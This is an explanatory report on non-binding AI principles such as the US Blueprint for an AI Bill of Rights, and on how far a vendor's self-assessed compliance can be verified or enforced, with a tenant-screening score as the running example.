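# Non-binding AI principles and vendor self-assessment: what they contain and how they can be verified or enforced

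## What non-binding AI principles and self-assessment are

A non-binding AI framework is a published set of principles or practices for AI systems that no law requires anyone to follow. Governments, international organisations and groups of companies have issued them. A well-known American example is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. Because no regulator is responsible for checking compliance, the vendor (the company that develops or sells a system) usually decides for itself whether its product meets the framework. This decision is called a self-assessment, and the vendor may publish only a line about it on a website.

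Suppose a landlord turns down an applicant after tenant-screening software gives her a low score. On the vendor's website, she finds a statement that the product follows the principles of the Blueprint. She wants to know what that statement commits the vendor to and who could check it.

The framework itself does not legally bind the vendor. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) opens with a legal disclaimer that compliance with its principles is voluntary and that they create no legal rights or defences. The applicant therefore cannot sue the vendor for falling short of the Blueprint, and the vendor cannot cite it as a defence in a discrimination suit. Civil rights statutes still cover housing regardless of what the vendor has endorsed, and a false statement to customers can be a deceptive practice under consumer protection law.

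A lawsuit over tenant scoring illustrates how hard it can be for anyone outside a vendor to check its system. SafeRent, an American screening service, scores applicants between 200 and 800 and tells housing providers to accept or reject them, according to *Mass rental applicants using housing vouchers settle discrimination lawsuit* (2024). Applicants who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers, a public subsidy, sued for discrimination. In a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (2022), their side argued that landlords could neither adjust the score nor see all the data behind it and how the algorithm weighted that data. SafeRent replied that it should not be liable because the landlord made the final decision, as Fortune (2024) reported. The judge refused to dismiss the claims on that argument, but the case settled without a finding on what landlords could see or adjust.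 Under the settlement, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new screening score that SafeRent plans to use.

### From principle to judgement

A principle is a general statement of what people should be able to expect from an AI system, such as the Blueprint's "You should not face discrimination by algorithms". Before anyone can test a tenant score against that principle, someone has to derive a criterion from it, a specific statement that is either true or false of a given system. One criterion might be that applicants with equally good payment records get the same average score whether or not they hold a voucher. Another might be that the software rejects voucher holders no more often than other applicants. If payment records differ between the two groups, a product can meet the first criterion and fail the second. Two vendors could therefore test for different things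 and both claim in good faith to follow the principle.

Once there is a criterion, someone has to gather evidence (test results, documents, logs) and judge whether it is good enough. *Conformity assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this process as demonstrating that "specified requirements" are fulfilled. A vendor that cites a principle without naming a criterion has not specified a requirement, so it has nothing to demonstrate yet.

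*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare by its Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, contains an early and unusually complete example of turning a principle into a criterion. One of the committee's principles was that no system of personal records should be secret. It derived from this a requirement that every organisation running such a system publish an annual notice. The notice had to cover nine items, including the categories of data, their sources, their uses, the procedure for contesting a record, and the name and address of the person responsible. Anyone can check whether a notice exists and covers all nine items, but checking whether its list of data sources is complete requires access to the system. Some of the committee's other requirements are less specific. One is that data be accurate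 enough "to assure accuracy and fairness" in decisions about a person, which leaves assessors largely to decide for themselves what level of accuracy is sufficient.

Recent methods for AI add more steps. The AI Ethics Impact Group's VCIO model goes from values to criteria, then to indicators and finally to observables. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) shows how the model treats transparency. The criterion is that the developer discloses where its datasets came from, an indicator is whether the developer has documented the data, and the observables include readable logs of training and operating data. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, adopts the same structure and extends it to measurements taken in simulation, such as whether the system detected a particular vehicle. It then works up from these measurements to compute a readiness score.

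A chain like this makes a claim testable, but it cannot show that the vendor tested for the right things. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) makes roughly this criticism of VCIO. The model produces a label that rates a system on each value, but a system can receive a label even if its ratings are poor, and the paper finds it unclear how the model's designers chose and defined the values.

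People also disagree about what should count as evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), the paper behind the AI Pluralism Index scoring scheme, gives credit only for practices that leave public traces others can check later. It separates policy statements from processes in operation, and it excludes anything behind a paywall or a confidentiality agreement because the people affected cannot inspect it. By that standard, the vendor's line about the Blueprint is a policy statement and proves very little. However, this rule can exclude useful evidence. The most informative evidence about a tenant score is probably the data and the weights, which vendors treat as secret, and an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement may see far more than the public can.

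Non-binding principles do not give auditors a bounded scope for each test or a way to trace each finding back to an obligation. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which draws on audits of more than fifty AI systems, lists both among auditors' practical needs.

### Who assesses, and what happens afterwards

Standards bodies sort assessments by who carries them out. NIST calls the supplier the first party, the purchaser or user the second party, and an independent body with no stake in their dealings the third party. In the tenant case, these parties are the vendor, the landlord and an outside auditor. Government can also carry out assessments where regulation gives it that role.

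The vendor knows most about the product and has most to gain from a good result. The landlord is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on people, and has some reason to want an honest answer, since a biased score could lead to a lawsuit against the landlord as well. However, if the SafeRent plaintiffs were right, a landlord may see only a number. A landlord who judges the vendor's product before buying it is making a second-party check, but one who later judges their own use of it is making a self-assessment. An independent audit is an assessment by a party that did not build, sell or buy the system. NIST notes in a training presentation that this party has no stake in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment. When ISO (2020) revised the international vocabulary standard for this field, it added separate entries for "impartiality" and "independence",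 so an assessor might have one without the other.

The same NIST presentation distinguishes two kinds of attestation. In a supplier's declaration of conformity, the first party states that it has met the requirements, while in certification a third party states it. The presentation also raises the question "What about assurances next week?" This matters a good deal for software, because a vendor can retrain a scoring model the day after an assessment and the statement on its website will stay the same.

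Verification means that someone else checks whether a self-assessment is true. Enforcement means attaching a legal or commercial consequence to a false claim or a failure to comply. People often confuse the two, but a scheme can easily have one without the other. In September 2026, six AI companies promised verification by signing an accord with President Trump under which each would work with an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. By December the White House had set deadlines for the companies, but LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that nobody knew what would happen if a company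 missed them.

Conversely, a law may punish false claims heavily while nobody outside the company can tell which claims are false. The rejected applicant needs both verification and enforcement, because an audit that finds bias does not help her much if the vendor can ignore it, and no penalty will follow if the bias is never found.

### Ways for a document to be non-binding

Four forms are common, and a vendor that "follows" a document has taken on something different in each.

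The Blueprint is a white paper. Its publisher states that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy", so it does not bind even federal agencies. It has no signatories, so vendors have made no commitment unless they make one of their own.

The parties to an intergovernmental recommendation are governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries, can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) carries a political commitment and an expectation that the adhering governments will do their best to implement it. It also calls on "all AI actors" to put its principles into practice. That includes a tenant-screening vendor, but the vendor is not a party to the Recommendation and does not report to anyone under it.

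A company that signs a pledge is easier to hold to account in public. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, meant to last until regulation on the same subjects comes into force. It sets no compliance check or penalty. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful than the best then available. A tenant score would fall outside those commitments even if a signatory sold it.

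Voluntary technical standards are usually more detailed because they are meant for engineers, managers and purchasers. One is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which the companies in the 2023 pledge named as an example of the shared standards they would develop or adopt. A buyer can write such a standard into a contract, which then obliges the vendor to meet it for that buyer.

### From 1973 to 2026

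These documents descend from a proposal for a law. In 1973, the HEW Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems set out five principles, now known as the fair information practice principles. No system of personal records may be secret. People must be able to find out what is on file about them and how it is used. They must be able to stop information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and to correct their records. Any organisation that holds such data must ensure the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse. The committee wanted Congress to turn these principles into a code enforced through criminal penalties, injunctions and a right for individuals to sue for damages, including punitive damages. It urged private organisations to adopt the requirements voluntarily only until the code became law. The Privacy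 Act of 1974 drew largely on the principles, according to DON CIO's *Fair Information Practices* (2010), a summary from the US Navy's information office, and a version that the OECD issued in 1980 became the basis of privacy law in many countries.

The AI frameworks kept the short list of principles but left out the penalties. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, as reported in AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Blueprint followed in October 2022. In its notes, the White House linked the Blueprint to both the 1973 principles and the OECD's, and took no position on any legislative proposal. In July 2023 seven companies made commitments that the Biden administration called a first step towards binding obligations. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists the companies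 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, identify as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". On legislation, the text says only that it may make sense over time. On 4 December 2026 a British foundation published the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of talks that King Charles III had convened. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

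### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether a vendor's self-assessment should be believed depends partly on the vendor's incentives. Economic models can be used to identify the conditions under which a seller that nobody checks would still benefit from telling the truth, but not how often those conditions hold in the market for tenant scores.

Experiments can isolate the effect of one measure. A researcher can give an ethics code to some people and not others, or have a person review an algorithm's output and count the errors the reviewer catches. The usual objection is that study volunteers may not behave like employees with sales targets.

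Learning what companies do in practice requires observation, for example comparing their published commitments with their published conduct, or checking whether legally required notices exist. This only captures behaviour that leaves traces an outsider can find. An audit examines fewer systems in more detail. It can establish whether a particular product met a particular criterion on a particular date, and how much weight it deserves depends on what access the auditor had and who paid for it.

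Legal cases show only what happens to a vendor once someone with the power to demand documents investigates it. They are a poor guide to how common false claims are, because they cover only the claims that a regulator or plaintiff chose to pursue. Many also end, as the SafeRent case did, with new obligations for the vendor and no ruling on whether the allegations were true.

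## What the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights asks for

The Blueprint is 73 pages long, and a vendor that claims to follow it could mean very different parts of it. The five principles take up three pages. Each is a sentence or two addressed to "you", followed by a paragraph of detail. Most of the rest is a technical companion, in which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gives, for each principle, examples of harm, a list of expectations for automated systems, and examples of laws or practices that already do something similar.

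The expectations are the part of the Blueprint that comes closest to criteria. Sorelle Friedler, then an assistant director at OSTP, called them "a sort of checklist for action" at the Brookings Institution panel *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The companion's introduction, which the White House also published as a web page, describes them more modestly as a basis for further technical standards in particular sectors. A vendor can work through a checklist today, but somebody would still have to write a standard for tenant screening, and many of the expectations read as though OSTP was leaving room for one.

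### Which systems count

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services.

The first part covers any software or process that uses computation to make or aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It excludes only passive infrastructure, such as web hosting and data storage. The second part narrows this scope. Rights include privacy, voting and freedom from discrimination. Opportunities include education, housing, credit and jobs, and critical services include healthcare and government benefits. An appendix of examples lists tenant-screening algorithms.

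OSTP deliberately avoided defining AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint, told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that a company can call logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, AI when selling it but deny that it is AI when it would rather not discuss it. A test based on impact prevents companies from avoiding coverage by changing the label. Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow interviewed alongside him, added that many of the most consequential models in lending and property appraisal are fairly simple.

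Business groups disliked the breadth. On launch day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022) objected that basic computing could face the same oversight as highly complex decision systems. The objection is fair if only the first part of the test is considered. A spreadsheet that adds up office expenses is an automated system, but it doesn't meet the second part. One that ranks rental applicants meets both, and its simplicity seems to make little difference to an applicant who is rejected. A weaker point in the test is the word "meaningfully", which OSTP did not define.

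The Blueprint asks for safeguards in proportion to the harm a system could cause, with additional expectations for "sensitive domains", which include health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance. The list is open-ended but does not name housing. A tenant score built on credit records probably counts as personal finance, but a vendor could dispute this.

### Safe and effective systems

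The examples of failure under this principle include a hospital sepsis model that performed worse than its designer had claimed. They also include AI cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result.

The Blueprint says developers should consult the communities that the system will affect, along with experts in areas such as civil rights and privacy, before there is a product to test. They should record the concerns raised and reconsider their plans in response. Companies may keep consultations before a launch confidential. Developers should then test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use, with the people who will operate it. A materially different deployment may need new tests, so a tenant-screening score that a vendor validated on applicants in one city might need testing again before landlords in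 another city rely on it.

The tests should compare the system with whatever it replaces, which is often human judgement. OSTP treats the performance of the existing method as the minimum, before launch and for as long as the system runs. If the system falls short, the options should include not deploying it or withdrawing it. This is one of the more useful expectations because it sets a benchmark, which most of the others lack. To use that benchmark, a vendor would need to know how well landlords chose tenants without the score, and probably few landlords kept the records.

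After launch, the organisation should keep checking predictions against what happened, not only against the operator's opinion of them. This is difficult for tenant scoring because when a landlord rejects an applicant, nobody learns whether she would have paid the rent.

OSTP also expects a documented justification for each item of data. A past correlation with the outcome is not enough on its own, partly because of feedback loops. In one example, a policing algorithm that learned from earlier arrests kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they regularly visited, even when those neighbourhoods did not have the most crime.

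### Algorithmic discrimination protections

OSTP defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, disability, age or another legally protected characteristic. Because the definition covers impacts, a vendor cannot answer a complaint simply by showing that its model never used race, but it can still argue that a disparity is justified. OSTP's list does not include holding a housing voucher, which would count only where a law protects voucher holders or where voucher status is a proxy for a listed characteristic.

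The first expectation is an equity assessment while the system is in design, or when a customer is acquiring it. Assessors should look at the input data, its history, and how the system might affect underserved groups.

Next, developers should test their data for proxies, meaning attributes that correlate closely with a demographic characteristic. They should remove any proxy they find, or at least make sure the model does not give it undue weight. OSTP sets no threshold for how strong the correlation has to be, so it is unclear which attributes count as proxies. Income and address, for example, correlate with race in much of the United States, but a landlord has obvious reasons to ask about income.

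A model can also discriminate through what it predicts. One widely used healthcare algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Black patients generally had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower priority. Checking each input for a correlation with race might well have missed this. OSTP separately expects developers to examine whether the target of a prediction measures what they think it does.

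Disparity testing is the most measurable part. OSTP names several measures, including performance for each group, parity between groups, and calibration (whether a given score means the same likelihood of the outcome in every group). It does not rank them, and they can conflict, as the two criteria for voucher holders did. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024), a working paper that compares the principles with the technical research, describes similar trade-offs under each principle. OSTP addresses the problem partly through procedure. It asks developers to compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact, and it asks whoever runs the system to document every remaining disparity and justify keeping the system in use.

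### Data privacy

Under the privacy principle, organisations should collect only the data strictly needed for a specific purpose, set a deadline for deleting it, and make protective settings the default. They should not shift risk onto users by asking them to consent to something they could not reasonably understand.

Under the Blueprint, consent should cover a specific use, period and recipient. If any of these changes, the organisation should ask again. An applicant who lets a landlord check her bank records for one tenancy would not have agreed to let a screening company keep them for its next model. People should also be able to see and correct their data, withdraw consent, and have their data removed, including from models built with it.

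OSTP asks that surveillance be strictly necessary, use the least invasive method and cover as few people as possible. It opposes all continuous monitoring in workplaces, public educational institutions and public accommodations. In housing, it opposes continuous monitoring that is likely to limit rights, opportunities or access.

The Blueprint sets a stricter expectation for sensitive data, which organisations should not sell or share through data brokerage agreements. Taken literally, this would make much of tenant screening difficult. At the Brookings panel, Harlan Yu of the advocacy group Upturn described a tenant who fell behind on rent during the pandemic and later paid in full. A data broker kept selling the eviction filing to landlords, who repeatedly turned the tenant down. A vendor that buys such records and claims to follow the Blueprint would have to explain how it interprets this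 expectation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022) that data privacy and AI are distinct issues and that OSTP had conflated them. Engler disagreed in the Brookings Institution's *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, arguing that the harms of algorithms are closely connected to how companies collect data. Yu's example of the tenant supports Engler, because the landlord's filing was accurate when it was made and the harm came from what others later did with it.

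### Notice and explanation

OSTP considers notice necessary for the other protections, because people cannot contest a system they do not know about. In one of its examples, an older client with disabilities lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not work out why until a witness at a court hearing said that the state had recently adopted a new eligibility algorithm.

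Notice tells people that an automated system is in use and who is responsible for it. It should reach them before or while the system affects them, and name the designer of each component and the organisation using the system. That organisation should also publish a plain-language description of how the whole process works, including what its staff do, and tell people when the system's uses or main functions change. In the tenant case, the landlord is responsible for this. The vendor can draft the text but cannot by itself vouch that applicants receive it.

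OSTP also wants organisations to test their notices on users. People, including those with disabilities and those who need another language, should be able to find a notice, read it quickly, understand it and act on it. A vendor would therefore need results from tests with real users as well as a published notice.

An explanation describes how and why the system contributed to a particular outcome, and people should receive it with the decision or soon after. OSTP counts any mechanism that gives people the understanding they need for a stated purpose as an explanation. An applicant who only wants to know what happened needs less detail than one preparing an appeal, who would need to know which records lowered her score so that she could challenge any that are wrong. The landlord, deciding how far to trust the score, might want to know how often scores in that range are wrong. OSTP expects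 the organisation to state the purpose and audience of each explanation, and to check that it suits them.

The Blueprint also says that "only fully transparent models should be used" where a risk assessment finds that the consequences are high, or where people expect extensive oversight, as in criminal justice. A fully transparent model is one whose full behaviour developers can explain in advance, such as a short table of points that an applicant could add up herself. A complex model would not qualify if its developers use a second method to estimate, after each decision, which inputs mattered. This is probably the most demanding technical expectation in the Blueprint, since it would rule out most large neural networks in high-stakes settings. But OSTP does not specify who assesses the risk, so a vendor could avoid the expectation by rating its own product as moderate risk.

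Finally, the explanation has to be valid, meaning that it accurately reflects the factors that led to the decision. A clearly written rejection letter might cite a short credit history when the main reason was an old eviction filing, and the applicant would have no way to tell. OSTP allows simplification where it is scientifically supportable, and it accepts that some detail could help people commit fraud. Outsiders can tell from the letter whether an explanation is prompt and readable, but they need access to the model to judge whether it is valid.

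OSTP says that complexity makes explanations both harder and more important, and that nobody should use it as a pretext for withholding them. This is a reasonable position on what people deserve, but it does not establish that a valid explanation is available for every complex model. Some vendors will say that their systems are too complex to explain. If that is true, a vendor that takes the principle seriously would have to use a simpler model.

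### Human alternatives, consideration and fallback

The fifth principle includes a human alternative, which lets people opt out of the automated system. It also includes a human fallback, a person who can put things right when the system fails, makes an error or produces a result that someone wants to contest.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights asks organisations to tell people briefly and clearly that they may opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative, and how. The alternative should be prompt and not unreasonably burdensome, and people should not be worse off for choosing it. All of this applies only "where appropriate", which depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, with a focus on broad access and protection from especially harmful impacts. A human alternative was clearly appropriate in Colorado, which required people claiming unemployment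 benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready human option, so many could not get their benefits. Tenant screening is less clear. An applicant might reasonably expect a landlord to read her file, but the test gets weaker as automation becomes normal, because the landlord might reply that everyone in the business has used scores for years.

The Blueprint does not qualify the right to a fallback with "where appropriate". How quickly help should come depends on the system. For voting, building access, critical healthcare and systems that can withhold wages, help should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. OSTP expects organisations to provide more staff and oversight where a system has more control over outcomes. It also wants them to test the fallback process on people who have had trouble with the automated system, since they are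 the most likely to need it.

A review must also have a practical effect. If the reviewer overrules the system, the organisation should enter the new decision in every component of the system, undo the consequences of the old one and take steps to stop the error recurring. OSTP gives the example of a hospital whose software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. The patient tracked down the cause and had doctors to talk to, but they were afraid to override the system and she went without pain relief. In a milder case, a landlord might agree that a tenant applicant's score is wrong and rent to her, while the vendor's database keeps the error and passes it to the next landlord.

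The Blueprint asks that anyone who operates a system or interprets its output have regular training, including on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output. It also asks organisations to assess whether human involvement gives appropriate results, because reviewers have biases of their own and may undo the safety or fairness that the system showed in testing.

The principle calls for human consideration of "adverse or high-risk decisions" in sensitive domains, but the companion's expectation covers only high-risk ones, with sentencing and medical care as its examples. Turning down a rental application is certainly adverse, but it is debatable whether it is high-risk. A vendor working from the companion might therefore leave the refusal entirely to software and consider the expectation met, even though this would not satisfy the principle.

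For sensitive domains, OSTP adds that companies should consider limited waivers of trade secrecy so that overseers can examine source code and data. These waivers would include access during legal discovery, under a confidentiality order if necessary.

### Reports and independent evaluation

Each principle in the companion ends by setting out how an organisation should demonstrate what it has done. For safety, the organisation should produce a regularly updated report with test results, error rates for each demographic group and a comparison with earlier systems. For discrimination, it should produce an algorithmic impact assessment that identifies who carried it out and lists the remaining disparities. For privacy, people should be able to ask what data an organisation holds about them and promptly be told what it is and who has access to it. Reports on notice should assess how clear the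 notices are and whether the explanations are valid. Reports on human alternatives should give the number of requests for review and the average and maximum waiting times.

For the first three principles, OSTP also expects organisations to allow independent evaluation by people such as researchers, journalists or auditors. Evaluators should get genuine access to the deployment-ready version, and the organisation should not be able to withdraw that access without a reasonable and verified justification. For notice and for human alternatives, OSTP asks only for reporting in the companion. A company therefore judges the quality of its own explanations and appeals process, which are what a rejected applicant is most likely to encounter. An evaluator with access for safety reasons could presumably test the explanations as well, but OSTP does not ask for this.

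In its letter, the Chamber of Commerce called access for outside evaluators "pointless" while there were no concrete standards for auditing AI. It quoted OSTP's call for "unfiltered access to the full system" but left out the condition that access be consistent with privacy, security and intellectual property law. The complaint about standards has some force when evaluators must judge whether a remaining disparity is acceptable, but much less when they are checking whether published error rates are correct.

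Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. OSTP wants reports to be public as far as possible, but accepts that intellectual property, law enforcement or national security may prevent this. The information should then go to oversight bodies, or to ethics officers responsible for protecting people's rights. A vendor that treats its scoring model as a trade secret could use this exception to keep most of its report from the public, and OSTP does not say who should decide whether such a claim is justified.

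### What an outsider could test

Someone with no special access could test a fair number of the Blueprint's expectations, mostly those about whether a document exists, what it covers or when it arrived. Other expectations depend on a phrase that leaves the decision to the organisation.

| Principle | An outsider could test whether | The organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | a current report gives error rates by group and a comparison with the previous system | whether publishing an independent evaluation is "possible" |
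| Discrimination | a published impact assessment names its assessor and lists remaining disparities | whether reducing a disparity is "appropriate", if no law requires it |
| Data privacy | a consent request names a use, a period and a recipient; a request for one's own data gets an answer | how far people can refuse consent without penalty, "to the greatest extent possible" |
| Notice and explanation | notice came in time and names the designer and the user; reasons came with the decision | whether the risk is high enough to require a fully transparent model |
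| Human alternatives and fallback | instructions for opting out exist; a reviewer answers; a correction takes effect | whether an opt-out is "appropriate" at all |

The phrases weaken the Blueprint to different degrees. "Whenever possible" usually applies to publication, so the duty to do the work remains even if outsiders can't see it. "Where appropriate", as OSTP applies it to opting out, determines whether a person can opt out at all.

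Many expectations fit neither column. Someone would need access to the model and the data, as well as an agreed threshold, to determine whether an explanation is valid, a proxy carries undue weight, or the developers used relevant data.

One defence of the vague wording is that the same five principles have to cover ankle monitors, plagiarism detectors, electricity grid controls and mortgage pricing, and no single waiting time or error rate would suit all of them. OSTP expected sector-specific guidance to supply the details. Until that guidance is written, vendors assessing their own products choose the thresholds.

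### The disclaimer and the exceptions for police and security agencies

According to the legal disclaimer on the Blueprint's second page, the principles are voluntary, and adopting them may not be enough to satisfy existing law. The White House acknowledged that some of the protections were already law, while others would need new laws or policies.

Under the disclaimer, the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement and intelligence work. Police may adjust or omit notice to protect sources and methods. For national security and defence agencies, OSTP points to their own AI principles, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible". The appendix of covered systems includes predictive policing, facial recognition and pretrial risk assessment, but the agencies running these systems may depart from the principles.

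At the Brookings panel, Yu said he was "extremely troubled" by this because these are the areas where people most need protection. He accepted that politics probably required it and still called the Blueprint a major step forward. The Brookings Institution's *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* called the exception for law enforcement perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation.

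OSTP offered the reassurance that agencies remain subject to other safeguards, including oversight by the courts. Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, told the same panel how facial recognition can escape that oversight. Police run an image through the software and get a possible match. They put that person's photograph in a line-up with others who look similar, and a witness picks it out. Prosecutors present the witness's identification at trial and never mention the software, so the defence can challenge the line-up but gets no hearing on the match that led to it. If Greco is right, the exception covers some uses of facial recognition that the courts do not oversee.

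### Criticism and defence at publication

The most common complaint was that nobody could enforce the Blueprint. Experts told Gizmodo this, and some critics there also feared that the principles could make harmful uses by police and the military seem normal. Engler responded in his Brookings article that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth" because the power to regulate lies with the federal agencies. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* reports that officials had described the same reliance on agencies on launch day. The housing department, for example, would investigate algorithmic discrimination in house prices.

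Venkatasubramanian defended the Blueprint by arguing that OSTP cannot make laws and that holding out for a law might have produced nothing. He hoped that states, agencies and companies would adopt the ideas piece by piece. Engler conceded to Hendrix that it was probably a mistake to call a non-binding advisory document a bill of rights.

At the Brookings Institution panel, Engler himself described a weakness in the plan. Agencies choose their own priorities, and "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing". *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024) later examined how federal departments had responded. Agencies' powers also vary. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could act against employers that use discriminatory hiring software but not against the vendor that sells it. Enforcement by sector would then miss the company that made the self-assessment.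 The *Opportunities and blind spots* article argued that self-regulation by vendors would be insufficient because companies generally profit from keeping AI opaque. The defenders gave good reasons for OSTP to publish a non-binding document, but those reasons do not make a vendor's claim to follow it more believable.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objected that the process had not been open enough and that OSTP's only formal request for information had concerned biometrics. The second point is correct, but OSTP also held six public panels and many private meetings. Its appendix lists the Chamber among both the organisations that answered the request and those OSTP met.

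In January 2023, Republican House committee chairmen Frank Lucas and James Comer complained that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework on the definition of AI and on what makes a system trustworthy. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* reported their letter. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, replied that there was no contradiction, because the Blueprint covers automated systems and does not define AI. This answers the complaint about the definition better than the one about trustworthiness. Her reply, which FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin* made public, also stressed that both documents protect intellectual property.

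In *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later objected to agencies treating the white paper as policy. It also filed information requests about the Blueprint's use in federal procurement. If an agency writes a "voluntary" principle into a contract's terms, a company that wants the contract may have little choice but to accept it.

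### Status since the 2025 change of administration

President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). That order built on the Blueprint but was a separate document. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website at the same time, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. It is still available in an archive of the Biden White House's pages, under a banner that labels the material historical and "frozen in time".

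The Blueprint's legal standing hardly changed under the new administration, since it had never bound anyone, but it lost the political support that its plan for enforcement by sector depended on. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan told agencies to repeal or revise rules that could hold back AI development, as Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance* reported. OSTP had once asked every developer for an equity assessment. By January 2026 its director, Michael Kratsios, had welcomed an instruction to NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary AI framework, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

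A vendor can still cite the Blueprint, and anyone can compare a product with the Blueprint's text, which will not change. But this administration is unlikely to issue the guidance that was supposed to settle what "where appropriate" means for a tenant score, so states, courts or customers would have to supply it.

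## How other voluntary frameworks compare

The Blueprint is one of many such documents, and a tenant-screening vendor can cite whichever one suits its product. The choice matters mainly if their recommendations differ. Several research groups have studied this by collecting AI principles and counting what they have in common.

### What the counts found

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) compares 84 documents found through web searches, existing lists and citations in other documents. It sorts their contents, which were coded by hand, into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

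*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, covers a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents from different parts of the world and different kinds of publisher. It groups 47 specific principles under eight themes. All 36 documents mentioned fairness and non-discrimination. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, and human control of technology in 69%.

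Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents for *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), almost all of them non-binding, and identified 17 principles. Transparency was again the most common, appearing in 165 documents, followed by reliability and safety (156), fairness (151), privacy (137) and accountability (134).

All three studies rank transparency and fairness near the top, so there seems to be broad agreement on which topics belong in such a document. The exact figures are less reliable. Privacy appears in 97% of the documents in Fjeld's sample but only 56% of those in Jobin's, probably partly because Fjeld's team chose prominent documents, which tend to be comprehensive. The number of principles each study reports depends largely on how finely the team divided similar material.

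Some of the documents are also based on others. In June 2019 the G20 group of large economies adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so a count that includes both texts counts one source twice. Some regions are barely represented. Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from individual African or South American countries, which were represented only through international organisations.

A bigger limitation is that a count shows whether a framework mentions a topic, not what it asks anyone to do about it. One framework might ask developers to release source code, another might ask landlords to tell applicants about a score, and a third might ask companies for an annual report. All three would count as transparency, but only the second would help a rejected applicant find out that software had scored her. Jobin and colleagues likewise found that the documents they reviewed disagreed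 on what each principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to carry it out.

Fjeld's team coded narrower principles that are closer to what an applicant would want to know. They separated telling people that they are interacting with an AI system from telling them that one has made a decision about them. They also coded the ability to opt out of an automated decision and a remedy for one as separate principles. Only a small minority of the documents included either the opt-out or the remedy, though nearly all endorsed accountability.

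### The OECD, UNESCO and EU principles

In its AI principles, revised in May 2024, the OECD asks both vendors and landlords to make people aware when they are interacting with AI systems and, where "feasible and useful", to give plain information about the data and logic behind an output. People adversely affected by a system should get enough information to challenge its output, but the OECD does not ask anyone to hear the challenge. In the revised text, the OECD also calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but the applicant would still depend on the operator choosing to use them.

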